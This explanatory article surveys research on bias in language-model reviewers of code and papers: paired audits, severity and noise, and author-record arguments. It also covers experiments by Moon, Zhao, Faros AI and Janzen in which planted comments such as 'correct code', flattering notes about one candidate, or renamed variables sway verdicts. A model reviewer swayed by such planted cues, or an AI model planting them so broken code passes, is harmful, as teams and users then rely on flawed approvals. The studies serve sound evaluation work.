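# Bias in language-model reviews of code and writing, and whether some authors are judged more harshly

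## How language models review work, and what counts as bias

In code review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. On GitHub and similar sites, the author opens a *pull request*, which shows the lines added and removed along with a title and a description. Reviewers comment on it, ask for changes or approve it, and once it has the approvals the team requires, someone merges it. Peer review of research papers works in much the same way, and a committee or an editor makes the final decision.

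Language models now do much of this reading. A *model reviewer* is a language model that scores, compares or approves code or text (research papers often call it an "LLM judge"). Its *verdict* is a score, a choice between two candidates, or a decision to approve or request changes. The verdict should depend on the work. Researchers have been studying how much it also depends on other things, such as variable names, the length of the comments, the author's name or a note that an AI wrote the text. They have also been studying whether this leads models to judge some people's work more harshly.

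### What a model reviewer receives and returns

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a good reviewer as one who checks whether the description states the problem properly and whether the change matches that description, then looks at logic, performance, safety and fit with the product. Intercom, a software company, assigns each of these checks to a separate model agent.

According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot tools, the software combines the code changes with context such as the pull request's title and body, adds any instructions the team has written about its conventions, and sends all of it to a language model as one prompt. GitLab, a competing host, lists the title, the description, the changed lines, the filenames, the old contents of the files and the team's instructions as what its reviewer gets, but not the author. Other set-ups do include the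 author in the prompt. In May 2025, a GitHub integration for Anthropic's Claude built prompts that began with an issue's title, its author's account name and whether the issue was still open.

Leaving out the author field does not make a review anonymous, because names also appear in file headers, descriptions and old discussions. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* mentions that Copilot now reads linked issues and pull requests too.

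Language models are commonly asked for a verdict in two ways, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls scoring and pairwise comparison. In scoring, the model reads one item, such as a function that adds up a customer's invoices, and gives it a grade, such as 7 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two engineers' functions for the same job and picks the better one. Ye and colleagues point out that context easily sways a score when the model has no reference answer to compare the work with. Pairwise comparison helps with that, but the order in which the two candidates appear can also sway the model. Approving a pull request is closer to scoring, with a minimum standard that the work has to meet.

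### Where model reviewers are in use

In March 2026 GitHub reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot's reviews were advisory then, and GitHub says they still are by default. Copilot leaves a comment, which does not count towards the approvals a pull request needs. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), published by GitHub on 1 September, introduced an option for administrators to let Copilot submit approvals that do count. The option was released in public preview and is off by default. But every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, so people who approve changes themselves can still see the model's opinion.

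Some companies let automated systems approve code changes without human review. Vercel, which hosts websites, describes in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* a model that reads the changed lines, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. Low-risk changes are approved automatically. Intercom reported that over 19% of its pull requests were approved with no human reviewer. In the largest published case, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) reports that a system called RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. RADAR is a series of filters, including a language model whose confidence that a change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10 before the system accepts it.

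Others keep the model in an advisory role. Anthropic sells a review service that ranks the problems it finds by severity and neither approves nor blocks pull requests. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own pull requests, but *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call".

The biggest test so far in research publishing was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers, but the committee members who decided on the papers could read them. Of the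 reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

How much a bias matters depends on the language model's role in the review. A person who reads a biased comment may ignore it, but a biased approval at Vercel or Meta determines which authors have to wait for a human reviewer.

### The claim that models play no favourites

One selling point of these tools is fairness. JetBrains, which makes programming software, says in *The Ethics of AI Code Review* that a model lets a team hold everybody's work to "identical standards", whoever the author is. It contrasts this with human review, where senior developers' code may get lighter scrutiny and an author's political capital can count. Biswas and colleagues sorted written feedback from participants in AAAI-26, some of whom named impartial review as a strength because it guards against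 the variability of human reviewers.

Neither source measures this, though the claim is plausible because a model has no office friendships and doesn't tire after hundreds of pull requests. The AAAI comments are impressions, and the conference hid authors' names from reviewers, so its AI reviews had few names to react to. JetBrains concedes in the same post that models can inherit biases from the code they learned from and so reinforce certain programming conventions. A model that applies the same standard to everyone can therefore still favor people who follow those conventions.

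### Bias, severity and noise

To test the claim one needs a definition of bias that does not require knowing how good each piece of work really is. The usual one is a failure of invariance: the verdict moves when something irrelevant moves. Take a set of pull requests, have the model review each one with some cue and without it, change nothing else, and compute

*effect = average verdict with the cue − average verdict without it, on identical work.*

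If the effect is zero, the cue makes no difference to the review on average. This kind of experiment is called a *paired audit*. The cue can be a *surface cue*, a feature of the work that does not change what it does or argues, such as a variable name. It can also be an *author cue*, information about who made the work, such as a name, an employer, stated experience or the label "written by AI".

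This approach grew out of early catalogues of how LLM judges go wrong. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues examined position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Ye and colleagues extended the list to twelve biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that cite an authority. To test for authority bias, for example, they attached an invented book citation to the weaker of two answers and checked whether the stronger one still won. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are dated, but later studies still use the design.

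Under this definition, whether a cue is irrelevant depends on what the team wants the verdict to measure. Ye and colleagues required that an edit not change an answer's correctness and that it preserve the meaning as far as possible. This requirement is harder to apply to code. A comment does not change what a program does, but it may well change how easily the next engineer can maintain it, so a reviewer that has to judge readability is right to consider it.

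*Severity* is how strict a reviewer is towards everyone, which is different from bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had several models rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on a scale from 0 to 10. When every paper carried the same statement about AI use, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an average of 8.08 and Claude Haiku 5.5 an average of 3.95. Flash rated 96% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while Haiku rated 7% that highly. This gap doesn't show whether either model is biased. If the same reviewer rates all authors, its harshness doesn't change their order. Severity becomes unfair when competing authors get different reviewers, for instance when two teams use different models and a manager compares their approval rates.

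Reviews also vary because of *noise*, random disagreement between runs. A model asked to review the same paper twice may give it a 6 and then an 8. A single pair of reviews, one with the cue and one without, therefore shows very little. To separate bias from noise, Ye and colleagues compute a *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the irrelevant edit, and a *consistency rate*, the share that stay the same when the model judges the unedited version again. If 88% of verdicts stay the same after the edit and 90% stay the same on a rerun, most of the instability is noise. Leysen and colleagues use the same kind of control when they ask how many accepted papers a second review would reject with no change to the paper.

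Averaging over many pairs reduces noise but not bias. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference within one pair has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is too much noise to detect a bias of 0.4 points. Over 100 pairs, each for a different paper, the uncertainty in the average difference shrinks to about 0.14 points, and the same bias is fairly clear. An average near zero doesn't rule out bias, because the same name could raise the scores of half the papers and lower the rest by as much.

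### Direct and indirect bias

Two hypothetical engineers, Mara and Theo, write equally good code that passes the same tests and does the same job. Their team's model reviewer approves any code that scores 7 or more.

In the first scenario, the reviewer sees a line about the author's experience. The team submits one of Theo's functions many times, half the time with "twelve years' experience" and half the time with "first year in the job", which is what Mara's profile would show. The average score is 7.5 with the first line and 6.5 with the second. The code was identical, so the line caused the difference. A change in the verdict caused by an author cue is called *direct bias*.

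A reviewer can be biased even when it can't see who wrote the code. Theo explains each step in a comment. Mara learned to program on a team that considered most comments clutter, and writes very few. The reviewer takes a point off any code with sparse comments, so Theo's changes pass with 7.5 and Mara's fail with 6.5. Swapping the names would change nothing, but adding comments to Mara's code would close the gap. This is *indirect bias*, in which the reviewer penalises a harmless style that is more common among some authors than others. If two groups do equally good work, but 70% of one and 20% of the other write in the sparse style, a one-point penalty produces an average gap of 1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5 points between them.

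Indirect bias is consistent with the JetBrains slogan, because the reviewer applies the same standard to everyone. Removing names does not remove it. Vendors openly admit to this kind of bias. GitHub, for example, warns that Copilot code review may favour certain programming languages or coding styles. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others, could similarly disadvantage engineers who write without that model's help.

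Whether the missing point is bias depends on whether the team's written conventions require a comment on every function. If they do, the reviewer is applying a rule that Mara could read, and if they don't, it is applying a preference it learned in training.

### The case for looking at the author

There is a serious argument that reviewers should take author cues into account, rather than ignore them as we have assumed so far. Some authors' changes contain more bugs than others', and no review catches every bug, so an author's record is evidence about the bugs the review missed.

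For example, one author's changes might contain a bug 10% of the time and another's 20%. Both authors get the same review, done without identifying the author, which catches 80% of buggy changes and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones.

| | 10% author | 20% author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buggy changes that pass | 20 | 40 |
| Clean changes that pass | 810 | 720 |
| Risk of a bug after a pass | 20 / 830 = 2.4% | 40 / 760 = 5.3% |

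Even when both authors' changes have passed the same check, a change from the second author is more than twice as likely to be broken, so a team that ignores who wrote a change loses useful information.

Meta's review system, RADAR, takes the author into account. Human-written changes qualify for automatic review only if the author meets requirements on role, experience and ownership of the code. For AI-written changes, the stored prompt, or "runbook", that produced them must have a clean 60-day record. Adams and colleagues explain that if two runbooks produce identical code, the system blocks the one with a history of reverts (changes that the team later had to undo) and lets the other proceed. By the definition above, this is an author effect on identical work. Vercel has a milder version, in which first-time contributors get a risk assessment but never an automatic approval.

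In both companies, however, the author's record decides how much checking the code gets, and the argument supports that use. Suppose the 20% author's passed changes go through an extra round of tests that catches five in nine of the remaining bugs and flags no clean changes. The risk falls from 5.3% to 2.4%, the same as the other author's, and the clean changes are at most delayed. Marking the author down works much less well. Rejecting a random tenth of the passed changes would leave the risk in the rest at 5.3%. A higher pass mark would reduce the risk to the extent that low-scoring changes are buggier, but some of the 720 clean changes would then fail because of who wrote them.

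The argument also weakens as the checking improves. With *p* for the author's bug rate, *c* for the share of bugs the review catches and *f* for the share of clean changes it wrongly flags,

*risk after a pass = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].*

If *c* rises from 80% to 99%, the two risks drop to 0.12% and 0.28%. If the check catches everything, both risks are zero and the code should get the same verdict whoever wrote it. No real check catches everything, so the author's record is still some reason to look again. It should not affect a score for clarity or design, because a reviewer can see those qualities in the code itself.

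This reasoning holds only if the cue predicts bugs. If both authors have a 10% bug rate, code from either has a 2.4% chance of containing a bug after it passes review, and extra strictness towards one of them is an unjustified burden. A history of reverts at least concerns the author's own code, but a first name or an employer offers at best a statistic about other people, and a team would have to show from its own data that it predicts bugs.

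Even a real record can be misleading. Adams and colleagues count, among other things, how often human reviewers rejected a runbook's past changes. If those reviewers were too harsh, their mistake carries over into the next decision. Extra testing has a similar effect. It finds bugs that would have gone unnoticed in a colleague's code, so the author who is tested more ends up with the worse record.

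## Experiments that change how code looks or is described, but not what it does

In the simplest paired audit of a code reviewer, researchers add a comment to a program or rename its variables, then check whether the verdict changes. These edits don't affect what the program does, so a model asked only whether the code works should give the same answer. In practice the verdict often changes, and not always in the expected direction.

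### Six altered copies of the same program

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, started with programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they picked 200 problems, and for each problem one correct submission and one that ran but gave wrong answers. They removed all comments from the resulting 2,000 programs. A model reviewer, which could not run the code, then read a problem and one of its programs, explained its reasoning, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

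They then made six altered copies of every program, each with one surface cue:

- a comment at the top with the words "correct code";
- an expert comment at the top, one of ten, such as "Because a professional software engineer prepared this, you can trust its accuracy";
- a novice comment at the top, also one of ten, such as "A beginner wrote this snippet, and it may be prone to significant errors";
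- a false description, meaning two or three comments in which OpenAI's o4-mini deliberately misdescribed the code, using words from the problem;
- random names, with 24 random letters in place of each variable name;
- an unused function from a correct solution to some other problem, which the program never calls.

Three of the researchers checked that o4-mini had left the code itself alone.

Moon and colleagues presented this work at a conference in March 2026, but five of the six models they tested came out in 2024 and the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in early 2025. Review tools now run much stronger models, so the effect sizes below probably don't apply to them.

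### Why correct and broken code need separate figures

A reviewer is accurate when it accepts correct code or rejects broken code. A cue that makes it more lenient therefore raises its accuracy on correct code and lowers it on broken code, and averaging the two can hide the whole effect.

This happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash on C++. Without any cue, it accepted 78.0% of the correct programs and rejected 67.9% of the broken ones, for an overall accuracy of about 73%. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it accepted 86.8% and rejected 59.8%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 73%, even though the model accepted over 8 percentage points more of both the correct and the broken programs.

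Acceptance rates show the cue's effect more clearly than accuracy does. The table averages Moon and colleagues' results over the five languages and shows how many percentage points each model's acceptance rate rose or fell when the cue was added. Without a cue, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of correct programs and 40.5% of broken ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer, at 66.0% and 20.6%.

| Cue | GPT-4o, correct code | GPT-4o, broken code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broken code |
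| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Correct code" | +6.3 | +11.0 | +16.2 | +16.8 |
| Expert comment | +1.3 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Novice comment | −5.2 | −6.3 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Random names | −0.3 | +4.5 | +5.3 | +10.0 |
| False description | −24.5 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.8 |
| Unused function | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +2.1 |

When both of a model's columns rise, the cue has made the model more lenient, and when both fall, it has made the model stricter. When only the broken column rises, the model is missing more bugs.

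### Comments that vouch for the code, and comments that warn about it

Two words with no supporting evidence raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points for both correct and broken programs. Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate for correct programs rose by 27 points.

The expert comments had surprisingly little effect, given that all ten also state that the code is correct. Each figure in the table is based on 1,000 programs. If a cue flips one verdict in ten, the uncertainty on such a figure is about one percentage point, so most of the expert effects are hard to distinguish from zero. Perhaps a bare "correct code" looks like a label left by an earlier checker, while a sentence about a master programmer looks like a boast. That is a guess, but the contrast shows that the effect depends heavily on wording, so a test of one "authority" comment is weak evidence about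 the effect of another.

The novice comments reduced acceptance of correct code more. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 4.2 to 6.4 points, depending on the language, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.0 to 18.8. Averaged over languages, the drop ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 14.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

Moon and colleagues illustrate the cue with "I'm new to coding", but each of the ten comments they inserted also warns that the code may fail. The experiment therefore can't separate a penalty for being a beginner from a response to the warning. A human reviewer who read "it might not work as intended" would probably check the code more carefully too.

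The figures suggest that the models mostly became stricter, not more careful. A more careful reviewer catches more bugs without rejecting more good code. GPT-4o rejected 6.3 percentage points more of the broken programs, but also 5.2 points more of the correct ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse, wrongly rejecting two more correct programs for every extra broken one it caught. The comments carried no information about whether a program worked, because the researchers put them on good and bad programs alike. Outside the experiment, some extra strictness could be defended if beginners' code really fails more often, for the same reason that an author's record of past bugs is relevant.

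False descriptions had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate for correct Java code fell by 26.7 percentage points when comments misdescribed the code. In one example from the paper, a program calculates how long a group of travellers needs to cross six cities. The model accepted the original but rejected the version with a false comment, repeating the false description in its reasoning to justify the rejection.

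This cue also occurs in real projects, where comments go out of date when someone changes the code and forgets to update them. A reviewer who cares about maintenance is right to object to a false comment. But the question in the prompt was whether the code did its job, and the useful answer would have been that it did, but that the comment was wrong.

### Names and padding

Gibberish variable names mostly made the models more lenient reviewers, especially of broken code. Moon and colleagues tested random names of 1 to 48 letters in Python code reviewed by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One-letter names made the model stricter than the original names did, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

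They suggest that the models take long names as a sign of sophistication. GPT-4o's results fit a simpler explanation better, which is that meaningless names make code harder to follow, so the reviewer misses bugs and accepts the code. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs hardly changed, while its acceptance of broken ones rose by 4.5 points. In the paper's example with random names, the model's reasoning was wrong, whereas with "correct code" and the expert comment, the reasoning was sound and only the conclusion was wrong. It is less clear why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also accepted more of the correct programs.

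Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding more did. Eight unused functions made the Python programs about six times as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the broken ones, up from 37%.

Asking for test cases first did not fully eliminate any of these effects. When Gemini 2.0 Flash had to write test cases and reason through them without running them, the words "correct code" still raised its acceptance of broken Python programs by 6.7 points, but the novice comments lost nearly all their effect.

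Moon and colleagues also conclude that larger models are no more robust than small ones, noting that false descriptions shifted the results of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B more than those of their smaller counterparts. This comparison makes the large models look worse because Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 21% of correct programs to begin with, so its rate could not fall very far. It lost more than three quarters of its correct approvals, falling to about 5%, while GPT-4o lost a little over a quarter, falling from 86.5% to 62%.

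### Notes attached to one of two candidates

The cue can also be in the prompt's description of the code. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only this description. They used 5,352 pairs of candidates from CodeJudgeBench. In each pair, one candidate has passed its tests and the other has failed. The candidates are new programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs to a faulty program in 2,409, and test cases in 840, one with the right expected output and one with the wrong one. The model reviewer first wrote its own solution, then compared it with candidates A and B and picked A or B.

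The paper lists twelve biases. The researchers tested one of them, position bias, by swapping the candidates. For each of the other eleven, they added a short note about candidate A in the same place in the prompt. One note described A as communicating "in a confident, constructive tone" and B as hesitant. Others described A as a refined revision of B, as following an expert handbook, as written in a style that 90% of developers preferred, as long and highly detailed, or as the work of a well-known model. The researchers added the notes regardless of what the candidates contained, so a note could be accurate only by chance.

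Every pair appears twice, once with the correct candidate as A and once with it as B. Zhao and colleagues define accuracy under a given note as the share of right choices over both orders:

*accuracy = (right choices when A is correct + right choices when B is correct) / (2 × number of pairs).*

Suppose the reviewer is right in a share *a* of cases when A is correct, and in a share *b* when B is correct. Then

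*accuracy = (a + b) / 2,*

*share of verdicts for A = (a + 1 − b) / 2.*

A note that makes A more attractive raises *a*, because it draws the reviewer towards the right answer, and lowers *b*, because it draws the reviewer towards the wrong one. If the two changes are equal in size, overall accuracy doesn't change. The bias then appears only in the share of verdicts for A, which would be 50% for an unbiased reviewer.

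The table applies these formulas to the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on the pairs of new programs. All figures are percentages.

| Note about A | Right when A is correct | Right when B is correct | Accuracy | Verdicts for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 58.4 |
| Confident tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 51.9 | 85.1 |
| Follows expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 51.0 | 77.1 |
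| Popular with developers | 58.3 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| Long and detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 29.1 |

Overall accuracy barely changes, but the share of verdicts favoring A ranges from 29% to 92%. Someone who tested only pairs in which A was correct would have reported that a confident tone raises the reviewer's accuracy from 61% to 93%.

The notes also made the reviewer look more dependable. With no note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict on a second run for 59% of the program pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With the confident-tone note, the rate rose to 86%. A model can therefore be highly consistent because it is steadily following an irrelevant cue.

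### How far the pairwise results reach

It is hard to generalise from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B because its 52.6% accuracy on a two-way choice was close to guessing, so it had almost no ability to judge that could offset the effect of the notes. It is also tiny by the standards of commercial review tools, with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

Qwen3-4B, the other small open model in the study, was more accurate on the same task, with 71% of its verdicts correct. The confident-tone note also affected it much less, raising the share of its verdicts for A from 46% to 55%. But it gave a verdict in only 44% of cases overall. In many of the rest, it kept writing until it ran out of space or started to solve the programming problem itself. Zhao and colleagues calculate accuracy only over the verdicts it gave, so a note could change the figures just by changing which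 pairs got an answer.

They also report results for a commercial model, which they call only GPT, that would be more relevant to a working team. Its accuracy on test cases fell from 77.46% to 62.51%. The introduction attributes this drop to a note about distracting extras, but the detailed results list 62.51% for the note naming a well-known model and 60.96% for the distracting note. To save money, the researchers tested GPT only with the correct candidate as A, so these figures cannot separate a bias towards one position from bad judgement.

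A more serious problem is that all 36 of GPT's overall accuracy figures equal Qwen3-4B's plus a constant: 12.48 points for new programs, 8.50 for repairs and 19.03 for test cases. For example, GPT's fall from 77.46 to 62.51 is Qwen3-4B's fall from 58.43 to 43.48 with 19.03 added to both figures. The accuracy of two different models would almost never change by the same amounts, to two decimal places, across eleven notes. The table probably contains an error, and GPT's results should not count as a separate test until someone explains the match.

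The remaining evidence comes from two small models in the same family. It shows fairly convincingly that cues matter most when the reviewer is unsure. When Qwen3-4B judged new programs, the confident-tone note raised the share of verdicts for A by about 2 percentage points on easy pairs and about 11 on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues also examined the internals of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. On one hard pair where A was correct, the model gave A a probability of 1% without the note and 71% with it. On an easy pair, it was already certain of the right answer, and the note had no effect.

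If this holds for larger models, better reviewers will be harder to sway on routine changes, and the remaining bias will affect the difficult ones, where mistaken verdicts are hardest for a person to spot.

### Coding style and newer models

Style differences more ordinary than variable names of 24 random letters can also affect how well models perform. *The Stylistic Blind Spot*, a paper presented at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026, introduces BenchPrism, a tool that rewrites standard coding benchmarks in different coding styles and measures how well models do on each version. Performance fell by as much as 14.92% and rose by as much as 7.51%, enough to change which model ranked higher. *TREAT* (2025), another test suite for coding models, found that performance fell by an average of 14.1% when code was rewritten without changing its meaning.

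Both results measure how well a model does its own work on restyled code, not how it reviews someone else's. They matter here because a reviewer has to understand code before judging it, and a model that misreads an unfamiliar style will probably review it badly too.

Some newer models still have this weakness. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) includes a test in which models answer questions about what short programs do. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than any in the 2024 tests, answered 99.24% correctly with the original code and about 76% after the researchers renamed the variables. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the original code, and renaming changed its accuracy much less. Renaming made little difference for most models, with an average fall of about 4 points. Because the effect varies this much, a team can't infer its own reviewer's weakness from a result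 about another model, even one of similar strength.

It is reasonable for a model to pay attention to names, since a variable called *total_sum* usually holds a total. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), in which renaming also shifted models' conclusions, describes names as useful signals that are not guaranteed to be correct. Problems arise when the name and the code disagree and the model relies on the name.

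Style preferences also differ between models. *Style Conventions Override Performance Predictions in Coding LLMs* asked ten models which of two equivalent Python snippets runs faster. In all 92 pairs, the more idiomatic snippet, the one an experienced Python programmer would consider natural, was at least 5% slower. The best model was right 79% of the time, while a simple statistical classifier using only 16 features of the syntax reached 92%. Every model was wrong almost every time, with high confidence, on at least one kind of idiom, but the idioms differed between models. The pairs were chosen so that a preference for idiomatic code would lead to wrong answers, so these are not typical error rates. But the models were judging finished code, as reviewers do, and the results suggest that a habit one reviewer dislikes may be acceptable to another.

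The findings above concern whether code works or how fast it runs. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) tested quality ratings by having nine models rate twelve pieces of code, ten times each, in four versions. When the researchers removed the comments, every model lowered at least one score. This is a weak result, since a model needed only one lower score out of twelve to count. It also isn't clearly a bias, because the models were rating quality, not correctness.

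### A vendor's test in which comments did nothing

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *The effort halo*, which describes how Faros AI tested whether its model reviewer is hard to fool. The company has an interest in showing that it is. Faros AI sells software that measures engineering teams, including a service that uses a model reviewer to compare coding models on a customer's own past work.

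In Faros AI's reviewer, one model explores the project and writes a weighted checklist of what a correct solution must do. A second model scores each patch (a set of code changes) against the checklist, from 0 to 1, without knowing who produced it. Faros AI took patches that had failed their tests and changed only the text around the code. Adding neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009, adding professional-sounding claims that the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the original comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was measurably different from zero.

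Faros AI tested whether a reviewer gives higher scores to patches with more logging and error handling, which make a patch look thorough. It added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches, and the average score fell by 0.05. The average fell by 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 in Go. Coding models whose failed patches scored suspiciously high did tend to write more logging, with a correlation of 0.71, but the experiment suggests that the logging did not cause the high scores.

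Some aspect of style still seemed to affect the scores. Faros AI compared failed patches by the same model in different harnesses, the software that lets a model search a project and edit its files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failed patches scored 0.68 on average with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent. The gap was also 0.21 for GPT-4o's patches. Faros AI attributes the gap to the overall way each system organises its code. It calls the effect the "effort halo", meaning extra credit for failed code that looks like the work of a careful engineer.

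That part is less convincing than the comment tests. Patches from the same model can still differ in quality, because the harness affects which files the model finds and what it tries to fix. Some failing patches are closer to working than others, even among those that pass no tests, and a checklist is meant to give the closer ones more credit. The comment and logging tests avoid this problem because they leave the faulty logic unchanged. Faros AI acknowledges that it reached the style explanation by elimination and hasn't isolated the mechanism.

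### Why the results might disagree

Moon and colleagues found that two words could raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for broken code by 17 points, but Faros AI found that persuasive comments vouching for a patch made no measurable difference. Both findings could be right, since the tests differ in several ways.

The checklist seems the most likely explanation. A comment calling a patch excellent doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the patch handles empty input. The reviewer in the contest experiment had to give a single overall verdict, which leaves more room for a general impression. A checklist would also explain why padding helped in the contest experiment but hurt in the logging test. The largest deductions in the logging test came from checklist items about whether the patch stayed within its task, and the contest reviewer had no such item.

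The age of the models may matter just as much. Faros AI does not name its two reviewer models, but it compares some recent systems, so its reviewers are probably newer than GPT-4o. A contest program in Python is also only a few hundred characters long, so one comment makes up a noticeable part of it, but a much smaller part of a patch to a large project.

The contest experiment also found large effects on broken code, so Faros AI's use of failed patches explains less than it might seem to. Faros AI didn't test whether comments cause good patches to fail, or whether renaming variables has an effect. It also tried no negative comments, so its results don't show how models judge a beginner who writes "not sure this is right".

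Testing the same model on the same code and comments, with and without a checklist, would settle most of this. For now, a model's sensitivity to comments probably depends heavily on how the team sets up the review. Greater length also doesn't consistently help. Unused functions helped broken programs, added logging hurt them, and merely describing a candidate as long and detailed made both Qwen models choose it less often.

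### What this means for authors

The experiments so far show only that the style of code can change a model's verdict. This leads to indirect bias only if some groups of authors use that style more than others.

Suppose that 20% of beginners' changes include a comment warning that the code may not work, compared with 2% of experienced engineers' changes. With GPT-4o's average penalty of 5.2 percentage points on correct code, beginners' correct code would pass 5.2 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.9 points less often than experienced engineers'. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap would be 2.2 points. The penalties come from the experiment, but the 20% and 2% are invented, and none of these studies measured how often beginners write such comments.

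It is unclear whether reviewers are harsher or more lenient towards people with unusual naming habits. Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly harsher on code with very short names, while long meaningless names made several reviewers more lenient. Leniency doesn't help authors much if the reviewer misses a bug that a customer later finds. Random letters are also a poor stand-in for real conventions, such as names in the author's own language. Removing comments did not affect the checklist reviewer's judgements, so it would not have penalised Mara, the hypothetical engineer who writes few comments.

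Only one cue in these experiments named a social group. Zhao and colleagues say that their "diversity" note uses a style preference as a safe substitute for a demographic trait, but the text they list for it reads "Group: minority groups". Both Qwen models chose the candidate with this label less often on all three tasks. For new programs, the share of verdicts for that candidate fell by 13 points with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and by 3 with Qwen3-4B. However, there was no matching note for a majority group, and other irrelevant notes, such as one about trivia and rich formatting, also made the models choose a candidate less often. The drop could therefore come from the word "minority" or from any strange remark about one candidate.

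None of the three main tests compared real groups of authors. People wrote the contest programs, but Moon and colleagues chose them at random and did not look at who had written them. AI models wrote the candidates in the other two tests.

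## Studies of gender and nationality in model reviews of code

In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) had model reviewers judge code submitted by real women and men. The reviewers approved the women's code in 70.6% of reviews and the men's in 62.9%, although the women's code did no better in tests. Janzen and colleagues call this a systematic bias in favour of women, but their data don't support so strong a claim. The reviewers never learned who had submitted the code, and the gap could easily be chance, because it comes from only 97 submissions, each reviewed by eleven models.

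### Where the code came from

The submissions came from an online study of 59 people in Europe with programming experience, most of them employed developers. They solved two Python tasks with a language model of their choice. The first was to write a function that sorts passwords into valid and invalid. Its instructions were in an audio recording so that nobody could paste them into the chat. The second was to fix a faulty function that counts valid hashtags. "Women's code" here therefore means code that a language model wrote, or helped write, for a woman.

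Models might write different code for women if women phrase their requests differently. Janzen and colleagues examined this in a first study of 753 prompts from 30 students and scientific staff. Women used more personal pronouns and hedges, and wrote "can you" more often, but the differences were slight. A classifier trained to guess the writer's gender was right for 62% of new prompts, while always guessing "man" would have been right for 58%. Seven models wrote about equally good code in response to women's and men's prompts.

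The eleven reviewers in the second study, which found the approval gap, came from four providers. One provider, Groq, hosts other companies' models, here two of Meta's LLaMA models. The table shows the share of reviews that ended in approval.

| Provider | Reviewers | Women's code | Men's code | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2 | 84.6% | 81.9% | 2.7 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 76.9% | 72.8% | 4.1 |
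| DeepSeek | 3 | 65.0% | 54.6% | 10.4 |
| LLaMA on Groq | 2 | 52.6% | 36.2% | 16.4 |

All four gaps favour women, but the models all reviewed the same submissions, so the gaps aren't independent evidence. If the women in this sample submitted slightly better code, every provider would show a gap in their favour. The models are also old by now. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest date from 2025.

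### What the reviewers saw

The review prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, tells the model to act as a senior software engineer, shows it the code, and asks for a one-word verdict, which should be to approve if the code is "correct, readable, and maintainable" and to request changes otherwise. The prompt doesn't include the author's name or gender, or any of the participant's conversation with the model. Two versions include a name, Jack or Sarah, but it belongs to the reviewer the model is told to play.

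This rules out direct bias, unless a participant left their name in the code. The gap could still come from indirect bias, a real difference in quality, or chance.

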